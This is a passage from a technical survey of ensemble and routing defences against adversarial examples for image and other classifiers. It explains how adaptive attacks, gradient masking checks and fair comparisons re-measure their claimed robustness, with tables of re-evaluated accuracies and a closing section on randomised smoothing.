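A more serious problem is that the proof compares attacked inputs from one class at a time, while the first stage of a router isn't given the class. In Tramèr and Boneh's invented problem, which has one strong feature and many weak ones, the two attacks are easy to tell apart within a class. But an l-infinity attack on class +1 produces the same inputs as an l1 attack on class −1, so the first stage cannot identify the attack from the input alone.

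This depends on the size of the perturbations. In the earlier example, the weak features add up to around +200 or −200 with a standard deviation of 100, and the l-infinity bound of 0.04 is large enough to reverse the sum. If the bound is only 0.02 and the strong feature always matches the class, an l-infinity attack on class +1 brings the sum to around 0, while an l1 attack on class −1 leaves it around −200. A defender who checks whether the sum is above −100 can then tell the two cases apart, and so label the input correctly, about 84% of the time. Separability therefore depends on both the data and the bounds, and a defender has to measure it again whenever either changes.

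### What the attacker gives up by misleading the first stage

Maini, Chen and colleagues also argue that an attacker faces a trade-off. A strong l-infinity perturbation that would easily fool the l1 specialist is useless if the first stage identifies it correctly and sends the image to the l-infinity specialist. To get the image to the l1 specialist, the attacker has to make the perturbation look like an l1 one, which leaves less of the allowed change for causing a wrong label.

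This protects the system only if misleading the first stage takes a large perturbation. It may not, since the first stage is a neural network and small changes fool neural networks. The attacker must also fool the specialist within the same perturbation bound. If the directions that mislead the two models are perpendicular, an attacker with an l2 bound of 0.5 can move 0.35 in each, which is 71% of the full amount. If the directions are similar, the attacker gives up even less. A specialist facing an attack type it never trained on may fail under much less than 71% of the usual perturbation.

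The trade-off disappears where the sets of allowed perturbations overlap. With CIFAR-10 bounds of 0.03 for l-infinity, 0.5 for l2 and 12 for l1, an attacker can change 277 of a picture's 3,072 values by 0.03 each and satisfy all three bounds, since the l2 size is just under 0.5 and the l1 size is 8.3. Such a perturbation has no single correct type, so the attacker doesn't have to disguise it.

All three specialists trained against sets that contain this perturbation, so each should resist it about as well as it resists its own type. However, the attacker can gain by choosing which specialist receives each picture. Suppose that each specialist fails on 20 of 100 pictures when the attacker stays within the overlap. An attacker who can send any picture to any specialist succeeds whenever at least one specialist fails on it, which is 20 pictures if all three fail on the same ones and 60 if no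 two fail on the same picture. A defence whose router the attacker controls is therefore stronger when the specialists fail on the same pictures, whereas a vote benefits when they fail on different ones.

In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, PROTECTOR outperformed earlier defences based on adversarial training by over 5% against the union of l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks. Maini, Chen and colleagues also report large gains against a wider set of attacks that includes spatial changes and recolouring.

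If PROTECTOR's 5% gain on CIFAR-10 is in percentage points, it can't come from routing alone. Even perfect routing among the three specialists that Maini, Wong and Kolter trained in 2020 would do no better than their single MSD model. PROTECTOR must have better specialists than those three, or it must have been tested differently.

### How often the router has to be right

The specialists' accuracies in this calculation are invented. Suppose each specialist correctly labels 65% of pictures attacked with its own perturbation type and 30% of those attacked with any other. If the router picks the right specialist for a share q of the pictures, the average accuracy is

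0.65q + 0.30(1 − q)

This is higher than the single MSD model's 47% when q is greater than 0.17 / 0.35, or about 49%, so a router that is wrong half the time would seem to be good enough.

This result compares an average with a worst case, which is one reason to distrust it. The 47% is a union accuracy, which is the worst-case figure. The MSD model's accuracy averaged over the three attack types is 55.1%, and the router has to be right 72% of the time to beat that.

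The calculation also assumes that the router's mistakes fall on pictures at random. Of 100 pictures under an l-infinity attack, the right specialist labels 65 correctly and the wrong one labels 30 correctly, which we assume are among the same 65. The choice of specialist then affects whether the label is correct for only 35 pictures. If the mistakes are random, the router can misroute 51 pictures before accuracy falls to 47%. An attacker who targets the 35 pictures where the choice matters needs to misroute only 18, so the router has to be right on over 82% of pictures to keep accuracy above 47%. If the attacker can misroute all 35, accuracy falls to 30%. It can fall further if the wrong specialist correctly labels some pictures that the right one gets wrong.

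The identification accuracies in the previous section therefore can't stand in for q, because they don't show which pictures a determined attacker could misroute.

### Good labels from a poor identifier

*Improving Hyperspectral Adversarial Robustness Under Multiple Attacks* (Soucy and Yasaei Sekeh, 2022) describes a router for hyperspectral images, which record many narrow bands of light at each pixel. The task is to label every pixel, for example with the crop that grows there. In the system, ADE-Net, a discriminator identifies the attack algorithm and passes the data to an expert network for that algorithm. The discriminator and experts are trained together, with an extra loss term that makes the discriminator's outputs on attacked data less similar to those on clean data. This term added less than a percentage point to accuracy on the main dataset, Indian Pines.

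The table gives results, in percent, on Indian Pines as Soucy and Yasaei Sekeh added attacks one at a time. They trained the single model on the same mix of data.

| Data | Attack identified | ADE-Net label correct | Single model label correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM and Carlini-Wagner | 95.3 | 80.4 | 78.8 |
| PGD added | 64.0 | 81.6 | 80.1 |
| Iterated FGSM added | 48.0 | 82.2 | 81.4 |
| Clean data added | 50.3 | 83.3 | 82.7 |

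With four attacks, the discriminator was wrong more than half the time, but ADE-Net still labelled slightly more pixels correctly than the single model, probably because most of the discriminator's mistakes were harmless. If the discriminator recognised Carlini-Wagner 95% of the time but only guessed among FGSM, PGD and iterated FGSM, it would be right 65% of the time with three attacks and 49% with four, given equal amounts of each attack. The measured figures were 64.0% and 48.0%. The same assumption fits the results on a second dataset, Houston, but not on a third, where the discriminator was still right 98% of the time with three attacks.

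FGSM, PGD and iterated FGSM all take steps based on the sign of the gradient, so an expert trained on one should also be fairly accurate on the others. If this explanation is right, one expert could have replaced these three, and grouping the attacks by perturbation type would have simplified the system without making it less accurate.

ADE-Net beat the single model by only 0.6 to 1.6 points on Indian Pines, and by 2.1 to 3.9 points on the third dataset, Kennedy Space Center. Some of this advantage may come from extra parameters, since ADE-Net has a full network for each attack plus the discriminator. None of the tests included an attacker who tried to mislead the discriminator.

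### Choosing a model for a whole dataset

Kocal, Gungor and colleagues (2025), in *ReLATE+*, use attack identification for a different decision. Their data are time series, such as readings from motion sensors, and they want to know which of 14 neural-network designs to train on a new dataset that may contain attacks. Training and attacking all 14 would take a lot of computation, so ReLATE+ borrows results from datasets it already knows:

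1. It looks for unusual frequencies in the data to decide whether the dataset is clean, partly attacked or fully attacked.
2. If it finds an attack, a classifier made of decision trees assigns the attack to one of two groups. The first contains FGSM and three iterative versions of it. The second contains DeepFool, the Boundary Attack and ElasticNet, which searches for small perturbations using both l1 and l2 penalties.
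3. It applies the attacks in that group to the known datasets and finds the one most similar to the new data.
4. It takes the three designs that best resisted attack on that dataset, trains them on the new data and keeps the best.

On six datasets, the second step was right 88.69% of the time: 92.21% for the first group and 84.93% for the second. Always choosing the first group would be right on four of the seven attacks, or 57%. When all the data were attacked, the attacks succeeded against the chosen model 1.9 percentage points more often than against the best of the 14, and 16.3 points less often than against a design picked at random.

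ReLATE+ came within 2.02% of the best possible choice on average across clean, partly attacked and fully attacked data. Kocal and colleagues also report that it used 77.68% less computation than testing every design, although the reductions they give for the three cases average 76.67%.

These results are little guide to how well a router would work for single images. ReLATE+ makes one choice for a whole dataset, so it can combine evidence from many inputs, while PROTECTOR has to decide from one. ReLATE+'s two attack groups also don't correspond to perturbation types, since the second mixes DeepFool with an attack that uses l1 penalties. None of the 14 designs had adversarial training, so the system chooses the least vulnerable of several undefended models. Kocal and colleagues didn't test whether the choice would have been worse without the attack group, so it's unclear how much identifying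 the group contributes. They also didn't test an attacker who tries to make one group look like the other.

### A gate inside one network

Liu, Tang and colleagues keep one network and give it a separate set of statistics for each perturbation type. Many networks use batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a layer with a running mean μ and variance σ² from the training data:

x̂ = γ · (x − μ) / √(σ² + ξ) + β

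The network learns γ and β, and ξ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Liu, Tang and colleagues found that clean, l1, l2 and l-infinity inputs produce clearly different means and variances in the layer of a CIFAR-10 network that they examined. A single average fits none of them well. Their method, gated batch normalisation (GBN), therefore has four branches, each with its own statistics. A small network called a gate estimates the probability gₖ that the input belongs to type k, and the layer combines the branches' outputs x̂ᵏ in those proportions:

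GBN(x) = Σₖ gₖ · x̂ᵏ

During training, the defender knows which attack produced each batch and sends the batch through the matching branch. The gates learn to predict each input's type, while the rest of the network learns to predict its label. Each normalisation layer has its own gate, so the version built on a ResNet-20 has 19 gates. On CIFAR-10, the first gate was right on 80–89% of inputs, depending on their type, and the last on 63–69%.

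GBN had a union accuracy of 48.7% on CIFAR-10, compared with 37.9% for MSD and 28.2% for training on all three attacks at once. All three methods used the same network and the same bounds of 0.03, 0.5 and 12. GBN's clean accuracy was 80.7%, slightly above the other two. It took 31 hours to train, compared with about 8 for MSD, and took three times as long to label a picture.

The comparison with MSD overstates GBN's advantage. Maini, Wong and Kolter reported 47.0% for MSD on a ResNet-18 at the same bounds. Liu, Tang and colleagues also trained MSD on a much larger network and got only 40.0%, so their version was probably undertrained. GBN reached 51.5% on that larger network.

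The attack results give further reasons for caution. One-step FGSM reduced GBN's accuracy to 56.0%, while PGD with 1,000 steps at the same bound reduced it only to 58.1%. PGD with that many steps should reduce accuracy more than FGSM does, as it did for MSD (46.4% under FGSM and 42.6% under PGD). The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, under the four parts of AutoAttack.

| l-infinity attack | MSD | GBN |
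|---|---|---|
| PGD variant, cross-entropy loss | 44.3 | 60.8 |
| PGD variant, margin-based loss | 39.1 | 58.9 |
| FAB, which looks for the smallest change | 39.3 | 70.2 |
| Square, which needs no gradients | 46.1 | 60.3 |
| All four | 38.1 | 50.9 |

Against MSD, the best single attack found nearly all the perturbations that the four found together, but against GBN, the four together lowered accuracy eight points further than the best one did. Each attack on GBN missed many perturbations that another found, so a fifth attack might well find more, and the 48.7% is probably too high.

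Some of the published figures also contradict each other. Another normalisation method in the comparison was 14.5% accurate under the Square attack alone but 40.8% accurate under all four attacks. This is impossible if a picture counts as correct only when it is classified correctly under every attack.

Liu, Tang and colleagues tested two attacks designed for GBN. In one, the attacker chose a branch and computed gradients through it, which made little difference. In the other, the attacker started from ordinary adversarial examples and changed them further to fool every gate. The first gate's accuracy on l1 examples fell from 85% to 48%, and the last gate's from 68% to 40%. GBN still labelled 71–73% of these pictures correctly, more than under ordinary PGD.

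This looks like the trade-off that Maini, Chen and colleagues describe, since misleading the gates seems to have undone some of the damage to the label. However, the attacker pursued the two goals one after the other. A stronger attacker would search for a single perturbation that achieves both. No independent re-evaluation of GBN or PROTECTOR seems to have appeared.

GBN also depends on knowing the perturbation types in advance. When Liu, Tang and colleagues left l2 attacks out of training, accuracy under l2 PGD fell from 69.5% to 41.8%. When they left out l1 attacks, accuracy under l1 PGD fell from 58.5% to 40.9%, while an MSD model trained on all three types reached 49.9%.

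### Weighting all the specialists instead of choosing one

Instead of picking one specialist, a defender can run them all and combine their answers. A plain average avoids the need for identification but allows a confident specialist to overrule the others. Suppose an attacker adds an l-infinity perturbation to a picture of a ship, and the specialists give these invented probabilities:

| Specialist | Ship | Frog |
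|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| l2 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| l1 | 0.02 | 0.97 |

The average is 0.42 for "ship" and 0.57 for "frog", so the ensemble is wrong, although two of its three members are right. A router outputs "ship" if it correctly classifies the perturbation as l-infinity, but "frog" if it misclassifies it as l1. A gate can instead combine the specialists using weights. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, "ship" wins by 0.59 to 0.41, so the label can be correct even when the gate does not assign all the weight to one specialist.

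Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture of Robust Experts (MoRE)*, train such a gate. If Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, the system's answer is

f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x)

where the weights wᵢ(x) come from a separate ResNet-18 and add up to 1. The experts include a model trained only on clean pictures, two l2 specialists and two l-infinity specialists. Xu and colleagues first train the experts separately. They then train the gate and each expert's last layer together, on PGD examples made against the whole system. Nobody has to label the perturbation types for the gate, which learns whatever weights lead to correct labels. Adding a new specialist also doesn't require retraining the others from scratch.

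The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, with an l2 bound of 1.0 and an l-infinity bound of 8/255.

| Model | Clean | l2 PGD | l-infinity PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| l2 specialist | 80.7 | 48.0 | 39.3 |
| l-infinity specialist | 81.3 | 35.6 | 48.0 |
| MSD | 76.2 | 43.9 | 42.8 |
| MoRE | 81.8 | 48.8 | 42.0 |

A router that always picked the right specialist for the norm would get 48.0% against either attack. MoRE matched that against l2 but was six points lower against l-infinity, where it did slightly worse than the single MSD model. Its largest advantage over MSD was 14.8 points, against RayS, a black-box attack with the same l2 bound, and it was 5.5 points more accurate on clean pictures. Xu and colleagues didn't report union accuracy. They also didn't compare the gate with a plain average of the same experts, so the results don't show how much the learned weights add.

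Weighting lowered accuracy more when MoRE included experts for pictures with artificial fog and snow. MoRE was 65.2% accurate on foggy pictures and 62.0% on snowy ones, while the fog and snow specialists reached 88.4% and 82.7%. Fog and snow change a picture much more visibly than an adversarial perturbation does, so a router could probably recognise them and gain about 20 points. Weighting is more useful for perturbation types that are hard to distinguish.

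Liu, Tang and colleagues compared weighting GBN's branches with using only the branch to which each gate assigned the highest probability. Accuracy differed by no more than 0.3 percentage points under l1, l2 or l-infinity PGD. The branches share almost all of the network's parameters, though, so choosing the wrong branch probably matters less than choosing the wrong model among separate specialists.

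Recent work has tried both approaches. *Divided We Fall* (2025) combines a soft gate, which weights several experts, with randomised adversarial training. *Backdoor or Manipulation?* (2025) uses a router to defend networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as the users of a social network. Its training encourages the experts to rely on different neighbours of a node, rather than assigning each expert a perturbation type in advance. The aim is for any given attack to leave at least one expert unaffected. The router then learns to recognise the pattern of the perturbation and choose that expert. This could help with attacks that fit none of the standard types, but the router still has to recognise a pattern that the attacker may be trying to hide.

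## Testing the whole defence against an attacker who knows it

Robust accuracy measured with one attack is only an upper limit, and for ensembles the true figure has often been far lower. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-tested thirteen published defences, three of them ensembles, and found attacks that reduced the accuracy of every one below what its designers had claimed. Almost all the designers had already tried an adaptive attack, but often they had reused one that beat an earlier defence without changing it to fit their own. Tramèr and colleagues used only known techniques, but no single attack would have beaten all thirteen defences, so they argue that nobody can automate this kind of testing.

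### State what the attacker may do

The evaluator first writes down the threat model. For the defender with three specialists, this covers the perturbation types and their bounds, whether the attacker may mix types, and whether the attacker has the parameters of the router and detector as well as those of the specialists. It also covers how often the attacker may submit a picture and what counts as a success. If the system can refuse to answer, the evaluator must decide whether a refusal on an attacked picture is a failure.

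Papers whose threat model leaves out the white-box attacker usually report a respectable accuracy measured only under transferred attacks. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that even the best transferred attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so a defence with no robustness could still score 50% or more on such a test. GAL came close to that score, although white-box PGD at the same bound defeated it completely.

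Another common mistake is to mix norms. The Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool attacks usually minimise the l2 size of the perturbation, so if a table lists them next to PGD under an l-infinity bound, they should look much weaker. If all the figures are within a few points of each other, the PGD attack has probably failed.

### Attack the answer that the user receives

The evaluator has to attack the complete system, including the rule that combines the answers and any detector or router. Attacking each member separately doesn't test the ensemble, as the transfer matrices showed. Tramèr and colleagues recommend starting with plain gradient descent on the whole defence, or on a close approximation of it, and adding complications only when that fails.

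The attacker's loss should also be consistent, meaning that a higher loss always brings the attacker closer to success. An averaged loss isn't consistent for a majority vote. Suppose there are two classes, and three members give the correct one probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.99. The vote is already wrong, but the average probability is 0.63, so an attack on the average would keep changing a picture that already fools the ensemble. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.01, the average favours the wrong class but the vote is still right, so the attack might stop too early.

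When an ensemble's members are trained to have different gradients, those gradients can conflict, and an attack that simply adds up the members' losses may make little progress. *MORA* (2022), an attack designed for ensembles, addresses this by changing the weight of each member's gradient during the attack. It found that all the recent ensemble defences it examined were less robust than previously reported.

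An inconsistent loss can still be good enough to break a weak defence. EMPIR takes a majority vote of three networks that store their weights and activations at different numerical precisions. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the average of the three networks' probabilities with 100 steps of PGD, although they knew this wasn't the right loss. The attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 1.5% at a bound of 0.031, so they saw no need to look for a better loss.

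Some components, such as a vote or a router that picks one specialist, have no useful gradient. Attackers usually get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real system forwards, but replaces the component with a smooth substitute when computing the gradient. For a router, a natural substitute is an average of all the specialists' outputs, weighted by the router's probabilities. The attacker then checks each perturbation on the real router.

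An attack that only tries to change the label is too weak to test a detector. One defence that Tramèr and colleagues tested adds random noise to a picture and flags it if the class scores change in an unusual way. Its designers reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The standard attacks are easy to catch this way because PGD produces abnormally confident mistakes and Carlini-Wagner produces pictures abnormally close to a boundary between classes.

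Tramèr and colleagues instead picked a clean picture from another class and changed the attacked picture until its class scores matched those of the clean one. This fooled the classifier every time, and the detector flagged only 17% of the altered pictures. When they also averaged over the detector's random noise, it flagged none of them, though it wrongly flagged some clean pictures.

The same idea should work against a detector that looks for disagreement among members. To disguise a ship as a frog, the attacker perturbs the ship image so that each member's scores move towards the scores that member gives a clean frog. If this succeeds, the members disagree no more than they do on an ordinary frog. The attack is harder when the members are adversarially trained, since Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the scores of robust models are difficult to match in this way. An evaluator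 should still try it, because a detector that does very well against PGD may be detecting only the overconfident scores that PGD produces.

### Average over the defence's randomness

Many defences add random noise, transform the picture at random or choose a random member. The gradient then changes every time the attacker computes it, and PGD wanders. The standard answer is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over n random draws r₁ to rₙ:

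∇ₓ E[L(f_r(x), y)] ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ L(f_rᵢ(x), y)

If an evaluation omits this step, the attacker's results tend to improve whenever someone adds attack iterations or random draws. The evaluation also has to repeat the final test, because the same picture can get different labels on different runs.

More attempts give an attacker a better chance of success, even without a clever attack. Tramèr and colleagues tested a randomised classifier that misclassified an unmodified test picture 5–10% of the time by chance. At 5%, an attacker who submits the same picture 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one wrong label. The defender can reduce this risk by averaging more random draws for each answer, but this makes every prediction slower.

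Randomised ensembles, which pick one member at random for each input, need more than EOT. If the defence picks member k with probability pₖ, its expected accuracy on a picture with perturbation δ is

Σₖ pₖ · 1[fₖ(x + δ) = y]

Suppose the defence chooses between two members with equal probability, and the attacker has an l2 bound of 1. The first member fails if the perturbation reaches 0.9 in one direction, and the second fails if it reaches 0.9 in a perpendicular direction. An attacker who follows the average of the two gradients moves diagonally, reaching only 0.71 in each direction, and fools neither member. An evaluation that used only this attack would count the picture as safe. But an attacker who ignores the second member and moves straight towards the first one's boundary makes the defence wrong half the time.

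Dbouk and Shanbhag showed in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) that adaptive PGD gives this kind of false security. Their own attack works through the members one at a time and keeps a change only if it doesn't lower the expected error. Under that attack, randomised ensembles that had seemed much more robust than a single adversarially trained model were less robust.

The gain from random choice is usually small. If two members are equally robust, each is right on half of the pictures where the attacker can fool only one of them. Choosing between them at random gives the same score on those pictures. Random choice helps only on pictures where the attacker can fool each member separately but can't fool both with the same perturbation. Either member alone would always be wrong on these, while the defence is right half the time. If they make up 5% of the pictures, the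 defence gains 2.5 points, which is about the same as the gain of under 3% that Dbouk and Shanbhag measured with eight similar networks.

### Look for masked gradients and unfinished attacks

If the attack fails, the evaluator has to find out whether the defence is robust or the attack is broken. Several patterns in the results point to a broken attack:

- Accuracy stays high at bounds so large that no defence could work.
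- Accuracy under a larger bound is higher than under a smaller one.
- A one-step attack such as FGSM beats an attack with many steps.
- An attack without gradients beats one that uses them.
- Accuracy keeps falling as the attacker adds steps, restarts or different attacks.

One ensemble in the study by Tramèr and colleagues uses error-correcting codes. Each member learns to answer a yes-or-no question about the picture, such as whether its class belongs to a certain random half of the classes, and the system picks the class whose pattern of answers fits best. Its designers reported nearly 40% accuracy against an attack with an l-infinity bound of 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Within that bound, an attacker can turn every picture the same grey, which limits accuracy to 10% with ten equally common classes, so the designers' attack must have been failing. They had taken the drop in accuracy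 at large bounds as evidence against gradient masking, although accuracy never reached zero.

The cause was code that squashed each member's output into the range from 0 to 1, took a logarithm and then, in the attack, took another logarithm, which made the gradients numerically unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed those operations and used a different loss, which cut accuracy to under 20% at a perturbation limit of 0.031. They then targeted each of the nine wrong labels, restarted the attack five times for each, and counted it as successful if it fooled the defence at any step. This brought accuracy below 5%, compared with the reported 57%.

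EMPIR shows the second pattern. The EMPIR paper measured 13.5% accuracy against 40-step PGD at a bound of 0.1. The later attack reduced accuracy to 1.5% at the smaller bound of 0.031, so the true accuracy at 0.1 can be at most 1.5%.

An attack can also be too short when nothing is masking the gradients. ADP, which rewards members for spreading out their wrong answers, has no component that should interfere with PGD. Its reported accuracy of 48.4% on CIFAR-10 at 0.01 came from an attack with ten small steps. Tramèr and colleagues strengthened the attack in stages:

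| Change to the attack | ADP's accuracy |
|---|---|
| As published | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three restarts | 7% |
| A different attack, moving along the boundary between right and wrong labels | 5% |
| Several repeats of that attack | 0% |

Accuracy under attack stayed at 10% when the number of steps went beyond 250, but restarts and a different kind of attack reduced it to 0%. Without them, 10% could have been mistaken for the defence's true accuracy under attack. Running more attacks that resemble PGD would have helped much less. ADP's designers had listed several of these, including the basic iterative method, which differs from PGD only in its starting point.

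*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) reports that the measured robustness of top-ranked CIFAR-10 defences changed by less than one percentage point when the evaluators used 17 attacks instead of one. Adding attacks should make similarly little difference to any well-measured defence, so a robustness figure that still drops several points with each new attack is not yet reliable.

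When a component masks the gradients, the attacker can compute perturbations on a smoother copy of the system and try them on the real one. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, faces this problem with a defence whose decision rule depends on another classifier's current best guess. A tiny change to the picture can switch that guess, and the gradient does not reflect the jump. Wang therefore attacks several substitute models, including the original classifier without the new component, and looks for the most harmful perturbation any of them yields. This is a stronger test than an ordinary transfer attack because the substitutes share almost all of the target's parameters.

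### Check the perturbations and make a fair comparison

A bug can make the attack too strong as well as too weak. An attack that breaks the bound makes the defence's accuracy look lower than it is, and few people question a low figure for a defence they already distrust. The safest check is to save the finished adversarial images and have a separate program confirm that they are within the bound of the originals and contain only legal pixel values, then run them through the unmodified defence.

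The last step is to compare the ensemble with the best single model that the same amount of computation could produce. For three networks, a fair comparison is a single network that takes about three times as much computation to run and is trained adversarially for as long. Grefenstette and colleagues' separately trained pair lost its advantage under PGD when compared this way. Without this comparison, any gain from extra capacity looks like a gain from diversity.

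Evaluators also need to set the limit on the attacker's computation carefully. Each PGD step against an ensemble of three models takes three gradient computations, so if an evaluator allows the same number of gradient computations against every defence, the attack on the ensemble gets only a third as many steps as an attack on a single model. The ensemble may then look stronger only because the attack stopped sooner.

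*CARE* compared three ensembles with nine single models on a set of network-intrusion records, running up to twelve basic attacks against each. The most successful attack on each model evaded detection between 96.6% and 99.7% of the time. The best ensemble, which combined neural networks with decision trees, was only one percentage point harder to evade than the best single model. Gradient attacks couldn't be run against the ensemble of trees, but HopSkipJump, which needs only the predicted labels, evaded it 99.7% of the time.

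### Ensemble everything everywhere

In 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence called Ensemble everything everywhere. It puts the ensemble inside one network, and it seemed to resist attacks without any adversarial training. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, describe its three parts:

1. It makes several copies of the picture at different resolutions. It shrinks each copy, adds noise, enlarges it again and adds more noise, along with random shifts in position, contrast and colour. The network receives all the copies stacked together.
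2. It attaches a small classifier to several of the network's layers, so that early and late layers each give a score to every class.
3. It combines these scores with a rule called CrossMax.

CrossMax is meant to stop one very confident layer from outweighing the rest. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest resulting score from all the scores for that class. Each class's final score is its k-th highest across the layers, with k = 3 in the released code. The following example uses invented scores, three layers and k = 2.

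| Layer | Ship | Frog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Middle | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Late | 0 | 12 | 1 |
| Average | 3 | 6 | 0.7 |
| CrossMax | 0 | −1 | −2 |

The attacker has made the late layer give "frog" an extremely high score, so averaging the layers also gives "frog". CrossMax gives "ship", as the other two layers do. The drawback is that CrossMax's result for a class depends on only a few of the scores, and a small change to the picture can change which scores those are. This makes the gradient a poor guide for an attacker.

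Fort and Lakshminarayanan claimed a robust accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, and higher figures with adversarial training. The claim was worth taking seriously. They had used AutoAttack, and the defence needed only one pass through the network. When they started from a blank image and changed it without limit to raise the score for a class such as "cat", recognisable features of a cat appeared. Robust models often have this property, which suggests that an attacker can follow the gradients.

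Zhang and colleagues trained the defence with its released code, which uses smaller models than some in the original paper. Under AutoAttack, the defence scored 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100. They then ran two tests for gradient masking, and the defence failed both.

In the first, they plotted the loss for small changes to a picture. The surface was full of spikes, where gradient descent would get stuck. Holding the random choices fixed made the surface much smoother, and averaging over the random choices left only small spikes.

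The second test checks the attack instead of the defence. The evaluator replaces the network's last layer and retrains it so that every picture is certain to have an adversarial example within the bound. An effective attack should find one every time. The attack from the original evaluation succeeded only 60% of the time, so its failures were weak evidence that no adversarial example existed.

The table shows accuracy at an l-infinity bound of 8/255 as Zhang and colleagues improved their attack. From PGD onwards, each row adds to the attack in the row above.

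| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Computed with a plain average in place of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Replacing CrossMax made a larger difference on CIFAR-10 than any other single change before the final set. Perturbations computed without CrossMax worked better against the full defence than perturbations computed on the defence itself. This is strong evidence that CrossMax mainly hid the gradients, because perturbations computed without it should have failed if it had provided real robustness.

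Taking the better result from this attack and an adaptive version of PGD gave an accuracy of 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and 13.6% on CIFAR-100. A classifier that labelled every picture "ship" would get 10% on CIFAR-10 under any attack. The figures come from only 100 test pictures per dataset, so sampling error alone puts the CIFAR-10 result anywhere from about 6% to 19%, still far below 62%.

An earlier version of this re-evaluation had a bug that let the perturbation exceed the bound of 8/255. The attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured the bound from the previous stage's output instead of from the clean picture. The perturbation could grow by 8/255 at every stage, and ended up as much as ten times too large. At 80/255, an attacker can change each pixel value by almost a third of its range, which would defeat nearly any model. Fort found the bug. Zhang and colleagues corrected it, merged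 their report with an independent evaluation by Schlarmann, Croce and Hein, and began checking saved pictures with a separate program. The corrected attack still broke most of the defence.

### Claimed and re-measured accuracy

All the figures below are for white-box attacks with an l-infinity bound.

| Defence | Dataset | Bound | Claimed | Re-measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
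| Error-correcting codes | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 57% | under 5% |
| EMPIR | CIFAR-10 | 0.1, then 0.031 | 13.5% | 1.5% |
| Ensemble everything everywhere | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 62% | 11% |
| Ensemble everything everywhere | CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 48% | 14% |

The "claimed" figures for Ensemble everything everywhere are those that Zhang and colleagues reproduced with AutoAttack. None of the defences in the table was adversarially trained in the version tested. The re-evaluations therefore provide little evidence about ensembles of adversarially trained members, such as those that Devvrit and colleagues combined by voting, but they are a good reason to attack such ensembles again.

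*Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) examined the kind of ensemble that *ATHENA* uses, in which each member has a different transformation. It separated 14 transformations that an attacker can undo exactly, such as flips and shifts, from 58 that lose information, such as compression and blurring.

On MNIST, a majority vote of the 14 members with reversible transformations was 99.7% accurate on clean pictures, but the transformations offered little protection against attack. The vote's accuracy fell to 33% on PGD pictures computed with a bound of 0.3 on an ordinary network outside the ensemble. It fell to 17% when Liao and colleagues computed the pictures on the member whose attacks transferred best.

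They also designed an attack on all the members at once. For each member that still labels the picture correctly, the attack computes a perturbation and reverses that member's transformation. It then combines the results into one change to the original picture, and repeats the process until it has fooled every member or reached a limit on the total change. With the two best ways of combining the perturbations, accuracy was 15–17%, although the perturbations were about half as large in l2 norm as in the attacks on one member.

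Ensembles with information-losing transformations kept about 50% accuracy under PGD, and adding more members hardly changed this. Liao and colleagues conclude that nearly all the robustness comes from the transformations rather than the number of members. But they measured the 50% only against transferred attacks, because they considered it impossible to carry a perturbation back through these transformations. BPDA was designed for that situation, so an attacker could try it, and the accuracy might fall much further.

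*CARE* reports one defence that remained effective, although it is a way of training on several attacks, not an ensemble of jointly trained models. "Avg" and "max" training follow a fixed rule, whereas *CARE* searches for the weights that let the model resist the most attacks at once. On the network-intrusion data, its detector stopped 98.2% of adversarial inputs from an attacker who also adjusts the mix of attacks, compared with 4.9% for "avg" training and 3.9% for "max" training.

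The gap is less impressive than it looks because, on every dataset in *CARE*'s table, the adaptive attacker's figure is identical to that of the most successful single attack. The attacker therefore gained nothing from adapting the mix beyond choosing the best of six attacks, and the defence seems to have trained on all six. An attack outside those six would be a better test. The result does show that equal weights can leave a large gap, since JSMA, which changes a few influential features, accounted for both low figures.

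### What can be proved

Even a careful evaluation can miss a better attack. In May 2026, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* still concluded that no defence satisfactorily combines scale, provable guarantees and practical robustness. It describes adversarial training as the approach that has survived adaptive attacks, though with lower accuracy on clean inputs and little protection against other threat models.

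Certified defences replace the search for attacks with a proof that none exists within some distance of a given picture. Randomised smoothing is the best-known method that works for large networks. It takes any classifier f, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the picture, and returns the label that f gives most often. If p is the probability of that label under the noise, and p is above one half, no perturbation with an l2 size below

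R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so a p of 84% gives 1 and a p of 99% gives 2.33. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

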